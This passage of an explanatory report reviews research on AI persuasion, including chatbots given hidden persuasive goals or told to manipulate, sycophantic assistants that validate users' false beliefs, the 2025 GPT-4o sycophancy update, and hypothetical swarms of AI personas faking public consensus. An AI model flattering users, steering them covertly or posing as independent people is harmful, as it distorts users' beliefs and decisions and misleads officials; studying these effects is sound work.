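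The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. The researchers compared so few versions that they could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results also suggest that the two effects have different causes. The prompt to supply facts was among the best at changing opinions but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine every tactic.

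The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Someone who has opposed nuclear weapons for years may sign because a chatbot asked her to do it now. Her belief has not changed, so any manipulation was not epistemic. Someone else may come to agree with the petition but never sign it. Counting signatures or votes would miss some people whose beliefs a chatbot changed and include others whose beliefs stayed the same.

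### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, which came closer than most to separating manipulation from rational persuasion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro model argued for one side of a public policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. In the explicit version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the non-explicit version, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts, which is close to the company's instruction in the referendum case. A third group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

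In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies in the explicit version contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% in the non-explicit version. Both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, with no statistically significant difference between the two versions. In finance, the explicit version did better on one of four measures. In health, the explicit version changed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the non-explicit version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

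Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about people's surroundings were associated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and the causation may be reversed, since a chatbot may appeal to guilt when a user is already resisting. Still, the number of manipulative cues a system uses is a poor guide to how many people it has persuaded. On policy questions, chatbots with a hidden goal were about as effective without instructions to manipulate as with them.

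Results from one country may not hold in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and most other experiments on AI persuasion have used only British or American participants.

### Newer models and human rivals

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with ordinary campaign advertising. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised by 13.5 percentage points the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, but they took far longer than the video, typically running to seven turns and about 600 words from the model.

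In November 2025 they tested newer models on 6,157 people. This time every chatbot argued against the participant's own view. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Both prompts together | Plain prompt | Prompt to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
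| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude also ranked first and Grok last on each issue separately, although the margins of error overlap for some neighbouring models. The prompt to use facts, which Chen and colleagues copied from the *Levers* experiments, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. A regulator who tested one model with one prompt could therefore badly misjudge how persuasive another would be.

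Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, later tested models released in 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The models moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for members of the public. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

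The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

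In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

### How long the effect lasts

The effects shrink quickly. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the experiment comparing models with debaters, 2,782 participants answered questions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

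Even so, the 1.9-point difference between the groups most of a year later is unlikely to come from participants answering carelessly or telling researchers what they seem to want to hear. Some critics suspect that both happen in such experiments, but neither habit would be expected to have an effect that lasts so long.

How long a change lasts may depend on the kind of belief. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after five minutes with a chatbot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy, but only about a fifth of that effect remained after a week. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement were still present after two weeks, though the experiment had only about 50 participants and the two-week result was barely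 statistically significant. The most durable large effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 points for at least two months. Specific answers to factual questions may have longer-lasting effects than general arguments for a policy.

All these experiments measured the effect that remained after one or a few conversations. People may talk to an assistant every day, and nobody has yet established whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

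### What happens when people know

Warning people beforehand weakens a chatbot's influence on their opinions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk about politics with GPT-4.1 or the newer Grok 4.5. Some first read a short notice that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Their opinions changed about 48% less than those of people who did not read it. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference, and participants' general trust in AI did not fall measurably.

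According to Bengio and colleagues, labels that only identify a text as AI-generated have not proved effective. Learning that somebody could have a motive may put people on guard more than learning that a machine wrote the text. If so, the secrecy in the referendum case could greatly benefit the company, although half of the effect remained despite the warning.

Using AI can also make people think less of a campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain read a description of a campaign that wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. The campaigner was either a person or a chatbot, and the stated aim was either to inform or to persuade. On a seven-point scale, people rated outreach by a chatbot more than half a point less acceptable than outreach by a person. When the campaigner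 was a chatbot, they also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid its future campaigns.

Yet these respondents were no less willing to take part in the conversation. They only imagined it, though, so their answers may not predict what they would do. In any case, this penalty can deter only campaigners who admit to using AI, and the company in the referendum case does not.

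### Outside the experiment

Most of the participants were online survey workers who were paid to give a chatbot their full attention. The actions they took afterwards required little time or money, since signing a petition takes a minute and the donations came out of a bonus of a few pounds at most. None of these results shows that a chatbot could make people change jobs or refuse a vaccine.

The test by Chen and colleagues suggests that surveys can greatly inflate an effect. Its campaign video raised support by 13.5 points, whereas the field experiments that Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers, had pooled in 2018 showed an average effect of zero. The comparison is not exact, because those campaigns were about candidates, and opinions on a single policy are easier to change. But the video would probably have much less effect on ordinary television viewers than on people paid to watch it.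 The finding that chatbots persuade more than advertisements is more reliable than the size of either effect.

Evidence from everyday life is limited. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. AI companies that investigated covert influence campaigns saw few signs that people widely shared the AI-written material. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it.

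A company that already runs a popular assistant can reach people more easily, because its users come to it. Even if they don't come to discuss politics, the assistant can steer their views while helping with another task. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased AI system. Their views shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias.

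As a rough calculation, suppose that one conversation about housing raises support for the proposal by 15 percentage points, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues measured immediately afterwards. To gain 5 points among its million users, the company would have to hold such a conversation with one in three of them just before the vote. If the conversations took place a month earlier and 40% of the effect survived, it would need more than four in five. Ten months earlier, even a conversation with every user would add only about 2 points. The company's best plan would be to steer its users in the last few days, or to keep steering them until the vote.

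## How ordinary AI assistants distort judgement without anyone intending it

A chat assistant can distort people's judgement even without a secret instruction like the one in the referendum case, because many assistants tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Suppose a woman says her sister ignored her at a wedding and asks whether she is right to stop speaking to her. Such an assistant will probably say she is right, and would have agreed with the sister if she had been the one asking. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the unintentional harms of persuasion by AI.

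### Why training rewards agreement

Developers usually train chat models partly on human judgements. The model writes several replies to the same message, and people pick the one they like best. A preference model, which is a reward model like the one in the *Levers* experiments, learns to predict their choices. Further training makes the replies it scores highly more common. The people choosing rarely find out whether the advice would have worked, and a reply that takes their side is pleasant to read.

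Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed when this method makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose that users state a mistaken belief and that a share p of the model's replies endorse it. For a small amount of training, p changes in proportion to:

p × (1 − p) × (average score of endorsing replies − average score of other replies)

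If 40% of replies endorse a mistaken belief and score 0.6 on average, while the rest score 0.5, multiplying the two shares of replies by the gap in scores gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024. Because the result is positive, the model will endorse mistaken beliefs more often. If corrections scored higher on average, it would do so less often. Such gaps were common in the researchers' computational experiments and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

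It is less clear that people generally prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human choices between replies. In two of them, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, the gap was 1.5 points. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The data sets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In those cases, voters on a public website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general.

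On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because early users liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

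### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The most extensive evidence from everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and summarise the patterns in them. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

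| What the conversation distorts | The forest example | Most common form in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The person comes to think that the forest is degraded scrubland | The assistant confirms what the user already believes |
| Value judgements | She cares about the forest, but the assistant presses her into putting economic needs first | The assistant passes judgement on somebody's character |
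| Actions | She wants to protect the forest, but sends an AI-written comment that does not reflect her position | The assistant writes complete messages for the user to send |

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that any of these things has happened to her. Epistemic disempowerment is different because it is a loss of ability, and the woman who sends the wrong comment could still have written her own.

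A transcript seldom shows what a user's values are or what she did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to distortion. They compare this to a doctor's control over a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether it happens depends on how the doctor behaves. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actual* only when the transcript contained signs of it, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

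Severe potential for distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300) for beliefs about reality and in fewer for value judgements and actions. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for value judgements. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

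In the severe cases described in the summaries, some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and the assistant answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Others asked it to judge a partner, and it called him a narcissist. Most of the potential for false belief came from the assistant validating what users had already suggested, and it rarely invented anything. Users usually came back for more validation.

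Some users who had sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, although some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs.

### What one in a thousand amounts to

Sharma and colleagues apply their rates to a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day. At 0.076%, about 76,000 conversations a day would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Another 48,000 a day would show signs of actual distortion, and 18,000 would show signs of actions that did not fit the user's own values. One user may account for many of these conversations.

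The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that other assistants and their users resemble Claude and its users. The classifier came within one severity level of human reviewers more than 95% of the time, but by that measure a moderate case labelled severe counts as agreement. When the true rate is this low, even rare mistakes can greatly inflate the estimate. If the classifier wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would account for 50,000 of the 76,000. Other errors lower the estimate. An initial filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant.

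The problem may also be growing. The researchers classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took months, so the release alone probably does not explain it. A shift towards personal topics probably does not explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

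The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential may have risen because people became more willing to confide in an assistant, or because different people began leaving ratings. Better models alone could also produce such a rise. Suppose 50 of 100 ratings are complaints about basic errors and 5 concern conversations with disempowerment potential. If better models cut the complaints to 10, 60 ratings remain, and the share concerning conversations with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 8.3% although their number has not changed.

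### What users approve of

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion than to conversations in general. Where there were signs of actual harm, conversations that had led to regretted actions received far fewer thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs still received more. Users can usually tell when a message they sent was a disastrous mistake, whereas those who come to believe in a conspiracy think they have learned something.

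The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether an Anthropic preference model would reward disempowering replies. They wrote 360 test conversations that invited such replies, drew up to 32 drafts for each and picked the one the model scored highest. Choosing from more drafts barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Judging by this test, training on the preference model's scores would neither create the problem nor remove it.

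### What agreement does to people

Transcripts cannot show what would have happened if the assistant had disagreed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is at fault in a quarrel. The voters had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

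The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, people who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed a human had written it, but they were swayed just as much.

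These effects may partly come from the disapproving model, since the study had no neutral one. Cheng and colleagues explain that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a study of 1,099 people. Compared with the neutral model, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. An adviser who disagrees may make people think again, while one who agrees may have much the same effect as one who takes no position.

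Making an assistant friendlier can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote real chatbot replies in a warmer tone, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. The models' rate of wrong answers to factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. The warmer models were also about 40% more likely to endorse a false belief the user had expressed.

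When three of the models were trained instead on curt, neutral versions of the same replies, they did about as well as before or better, so warmth, rather than retraining itself, seems to have caused the errors. The warmer models scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. A developer who relied on such tests could release a less truthful assistant without noticing.

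### Weeks of use and personalised assistants

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Every other day, some discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and others used none. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more understood over time, but no more certain that they were right. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contacts 5.51 out of 7, slightly below the 5.70 among users of the neutral assistant, but did not spend less time with other people.

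An assistant that remembers its users could have stronger effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the question and found that, across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 points. But a more agreeable reply does not necessarily change the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Google DeepMind researchers to test the effects on users. For five days, 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user.

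Users of all three versions felt closer to the assistant as the days passed and found it more competent. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness, regret or the number of impossible suggestions people accepted in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people with personalised assistants were less inclined to follow the advice, though the gap narrowed later. People with the memory-based or unpersonalised version ended the week less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those with the questionnaire version did not.

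The DeepMind team attributes most of the changes to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but because every participant used an assistant, some of the change could come from getting used to the daily surveys. Five days is also short compared with the months people spend using commercial products.

### No intent, no sponsor and a satisfied user

Suppose the company in the referendum case never gave its secret instruction, and its assistant merely agrees with people. A supporter of the housing proposal asks whether its opponents are selfish, and the assistant says yes. An opponent asks whether the supporters are controlled by developers, and it says yes again. Support stays at 40%, so an opinion poll would show no change, although both users may now think worse of neighbours who disagree with them.

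As with social media feeds, a law that required intent would be hard to apply. A developer could still be at fault through negligence, which is how Klenk understands manipulation in general. OpenAI's account of the 2025 update made the risk public, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable now. Some checks also take little effort. In a two-day trial with 119 people, the DeepMind team noticed its assistant heightening the emotion in conversations and changed the assistant's instructions before the main study.

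Deciding how much agreement is careless would be harder. An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so a court would have to decide whether the woman at the wedding was right to be angry with her sister. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built software to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement. It matched human reviewers in about 92% of cases, after the reviewers had discussed the cases they disagreed on.

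The company also gains nothing from any particular belief, though it may gain if the user returns, whether she has decided to forgive her sister or to cut her off. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to treat sycophancy as a distinct category of harm, partly because this incentive makes the market unlikely to correct the problem. But hairdressers and hotels also profit from pleasing people, so the incentive cannot be all that makes sycophancy wrong. Usually there is no obvious damage either. The lawsuits over suicides and other deaths that Business Standard describes are exceptions, because they involve physical injury.

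Consent might be the company's best defence. A surgeon may cut a patient because the patient agreed to it, and users seem to agree enthusiastically to sycophantic assistants. But a thumbs-up shows only that a user liked an answer, not that she agreed beforehand to an assistant that would take her side whatever she had done. Her approval is also partly a result of the sycophancy it would excuse. Participants in the *Science* study often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so they approved of them in the mistaken belief that they were impartial.

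Consent still matters despite this argument. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% wanted to go on talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some people apparently want comfort more than criticism and might choose the same assistant if the company described it honestly. A law that ignored their choice would protect them against their own wishes.

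The law also cannot rely on users to complain. Some may sue over a message they regret sending, but users who still believe what the assistant told them have no reason to.

### When deferring to an assistant is reasonable

Some of what Sharma and colleagues measured may be ordinary reliance on advice. Someone who cannot understand her lease, for example, may be wise to let an assistant write to her landlord. The researchers accept that deference need not be harmful, since children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors. They also do not count every lost skill as disempowerment, because someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has not lost touch with reality or her own values. They add that the high ratings for flagged conversations could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

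This defence works if the adviser is more reliable than the person asking and does not just repeat her opinion. Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that he was in the wrong in a quarrel. He asks an assistant that reassures 51% of people who were in the wrong, the rate in the *Science* study, and 90% of people who were in the right, a figure invented for this example. If it reassures him, the probability that he was in the right rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.51), or about 64%. If he mistakes it for a strict adviser that reassures only 10% of people in the wrong, he will put the probability at 90%. It was reasonable for him to ask, but this mistake makes him far more confident in the answer than he should be.

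Telling users about sycophancy might let them correct for it, but it may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user who revises her beliefs by exactly the right amount after each reply, given what she assumes about the chatbot. She could become confident in a false belief even when the chatbot made no false claims and she knew it might be sycophantic. The result comes from a mathematical model of someone who talks only to a chatbot, whereas real people can ask a friend. But in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had just talked a problem through with a sycophantic assistant felt less need to discuss it with anyone else.

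## How a false appearance of public agreement is produced

A campaign can make the public seem to agree without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the company in the referendum case doesn't try to influence its users and instead sends the city council 20,000 emails in favour of the housing proposal, signed with the names of people who never wrote them. Support among voters stays at 40%, but a councillor who reads the emails will think the city is enthusiastic about the proposal. This tactic is often called astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass, because it imitates a grassroots movement.

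Each message needs a sender who seems to exist, so the organiser invents people or uses the names of real ones. The wording has to vary, because thousands of identical emails look like the work of one person. The messages also have to arrive at a plausible pace and reach somebody who cares how many there are, such as a regulator, a journalist or a reader of online comments. Language models have made it almost effortless to vary the wording, but they do not supply the names of real people.

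### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally, and received more than 22 million. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The table combines figures from Arbel (2021), *New York Attorney General*, and Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

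| Who submitted the comments | Number | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing firms working for the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For |
| A 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | Against |
| An unidentified source | 1.6 million | Against |
| Everyone else | Over 4 million | Mixed |

The industry's campaign used real people's names. Broadband for America, a group funded by internet providers, spent $4.2 million on it, or about 50 cents a comment. Most of the names were supposed to come from websites that offered rewards, such as discounted children's films, in exchange for personal details. The campaign's appeal appeared beside the offer, and visitors could agree to join. Instead, firms copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had agreed. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. A comment urging repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam,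 who had died seven years earlier. The 19-year-old, by contrast, used software that made up names and addresses.

The two sides had almost equal numbers of fake comments. According to the industry's internal documents, its campaign was meant to give the FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repealing the net neutrality rules. The industry was not relying on the number of comments to persuade the FCC. Pai had voted against the rules in 2015 and had proposed the repeal himself, so he would almost certainly have supported it without the campaign.

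The marketing firms were penalised for how they had used people's identities. Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to The Independent. The broadband companies paid nothing, because James found no evidence that they or their lobbyists had direct knowledge of the fraud. She found it troubling that the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement, but she did not conclude that the broadband companies had broken New York law. As in the Cambridge Analytica cases, no penalty depended on whether the campaign had misled anyone about public opinion.

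### Letters to regulators in 2025 and 2026

In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators had caught the fake comments sent to the FCC because they were crude, and warned that AI could soon produce convincing ones in bulk. Several later campaigns seem to fit this warning, but the evidence that AI wrote their letters is weak.

The most prominent case concerned the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution across much of Southern California. In June 2025 its board was deciding whether to impose fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board's agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. The board rejected the fees by seven votes to five. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*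 (2026) reported that a consultant, Matt Klink, had run the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink replied that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, so the board might have reached the same decision without the emails.

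The number of false emails is also unclear. Staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and only five replied. Two had sent or approved a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were typical, the sample is so small that anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails could have been unauthorised. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three had forgotten. He also said that AI had not written these letters, but declined to explain how the company had produced them. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid.

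As the story spread, people told it less cautiously. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces a letter in which a coalition of Californian local governments told legislators that a consultant had used AI to write the emails. The coalition also wrote that "many" of the people contacted had not known about the emails, but the number was three.

Other cases have similar gaps. A business group used another platform, Speak4, to send letters to the Bay Area's air regulator, and ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* they had not written the letters sent in their names. The group denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). In North Carolina, elected officials checked some emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that several of the supposed senders had never heard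 of the emails. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, called for investigations into fraud and identity theft in the California campaigns.

Crude fakes are still common enough to fool a casual reader. In 2026 the US Department of Labor invited comments on a rule that would make it easier for retirement plans to invest in cryptocurrency and private equity. The New Republic's *Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There's Just One Catch*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, describes close to 12,000 suspicious comments supporting the rule. They followed five templates, arrived within a week and made up most of the support. At least two used the names of dead people. Opponents sent about 30,000 comments, nearly all in varied language and spread over nine weeks. Whoever organised the suspicious comments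 probably did not use AI to write them, since a language model could easily have varied the wording. Three members of Congress asked the Attorney General and the FBI to investigate, according to The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call*.

### What officials do with a count

The Department of Labor responded that it considers the substance of a comment, not who sent it or how many people made the same point. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American federal agencies make rules, does not require them to consider the volume of comments. Both used to read and answer such comments as federal officials, and they add that high totals still attract attention and serve as a rough gauge of public support.

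Until September 2026, anyone could inflate a proposal's public comment count without inventing any commenters. The federal website for comments, regulations.gov, asked people who attached a file how many people or organisations it represented, and added any number up to 999,999 to the count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true figure was about 164,000. Some of that gap may come from legitimate entries, because a group that uploaded a petition could properly report how many people had signed it. The agency that runs the website removed the question on 4 September.

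The difference between what the law requires and how people read the numbers could matter in court. In the United States it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, meaning one that could influence the agency's decision. Someone who sent letters under false names could argue that the letters could not have influenced a department that ignores names and numbers. Prosecutors could reply that a falsehood only has to be capable of influencing officials, whether or not it did.

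### Coordinated AI personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (published in *Science* in January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of campaigns that would be harder to recognise. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents, programs that can act on their own towards a goal, with five features. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in different voices, adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

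In the months before the housing vote, for example, 30 such accounts might join a neighbourhood forum. One would post about gardening and another would complain about the buses, and they would mention the proposal only occasionally. When a remark about rents got a good response, other accounts would make the same point in their own words. Platforms usually find networks of fake accounts by looking for users who behave too much alike, so these accounts would be hard to detect.

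Members of the forum could easily mistake the accounts for independent witnesses. Suppose a woman thinks the proposal has an even chance of lowering rents, and that any one neighbour is right about such questions 60% of the time. If ten neighbours independently tell her that rents will fall, the odds that they are right are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If one operator controls all ten accounts, she has heard only one opinion, and the probability should be 60% at most. The accounts can mislead her without making any false claims about rents, because they falsely appear to belong to ten people.

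Large-scale influence campaigns run by fully autonomous AI swarms remain mostly a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that they are happening. They expect people to keep running influence campaigns for now, while AI supplies translations, varied messages and believable personas.

Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, so a false consensus online would directly reach only a minority there. But that minority includes many of the journalists, civil servants and politicians who set the national agenda, and they could mistake what they read for the opinion of the whole country.

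### Whether a false majority changes opinions

The best-known real campaign was run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used fake accounts on Twitter around the 2016 American presidential election. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and the campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge in their *Science* article. They argue that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human staff. AI could plausibly do that, but cheaper messages would still have to reach people who did not already agree with them.

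Experiments suggest that an apparent majority can somewhat influence people's beliefs. In *Science by social media* (2019), a representative sample of Americans read a blog post about climate change, followed by ten comments from invented people. When the comments rejected the post, participants thought fewer other readers agreed with it, and this impression partly shaped their own beliefs.

It is less clear that AI makes the technique more effective. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw repeated posts supporting a false claim. Those who saw versions reworded by AI estimated public agreement with the claim to be 1.7 points higher than a control group did. Identical copies raised the estimate by 1.2 points. Neither that increase nor the difference between the two kinds of post was statistically significant. Rewording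 may therefore help a campaign mainly by making it harder to detect.

*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) compared Twitter users who had interacted with probable bots during Extinction Rebellion's climate protests with similar users who had not. Supporters and neutral users posted more negatively after contact with bots, but opponents did not. The two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed, and people can post more negatively about a movement without changing their minds about it.

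These effects are much less certain than those of a conversation with a chatbot. A stronger reason for concern is that officials may act on the apparent views of a majority that doesn't exist, even if no citizen believes it is real.

### Form letters and the Californian ban

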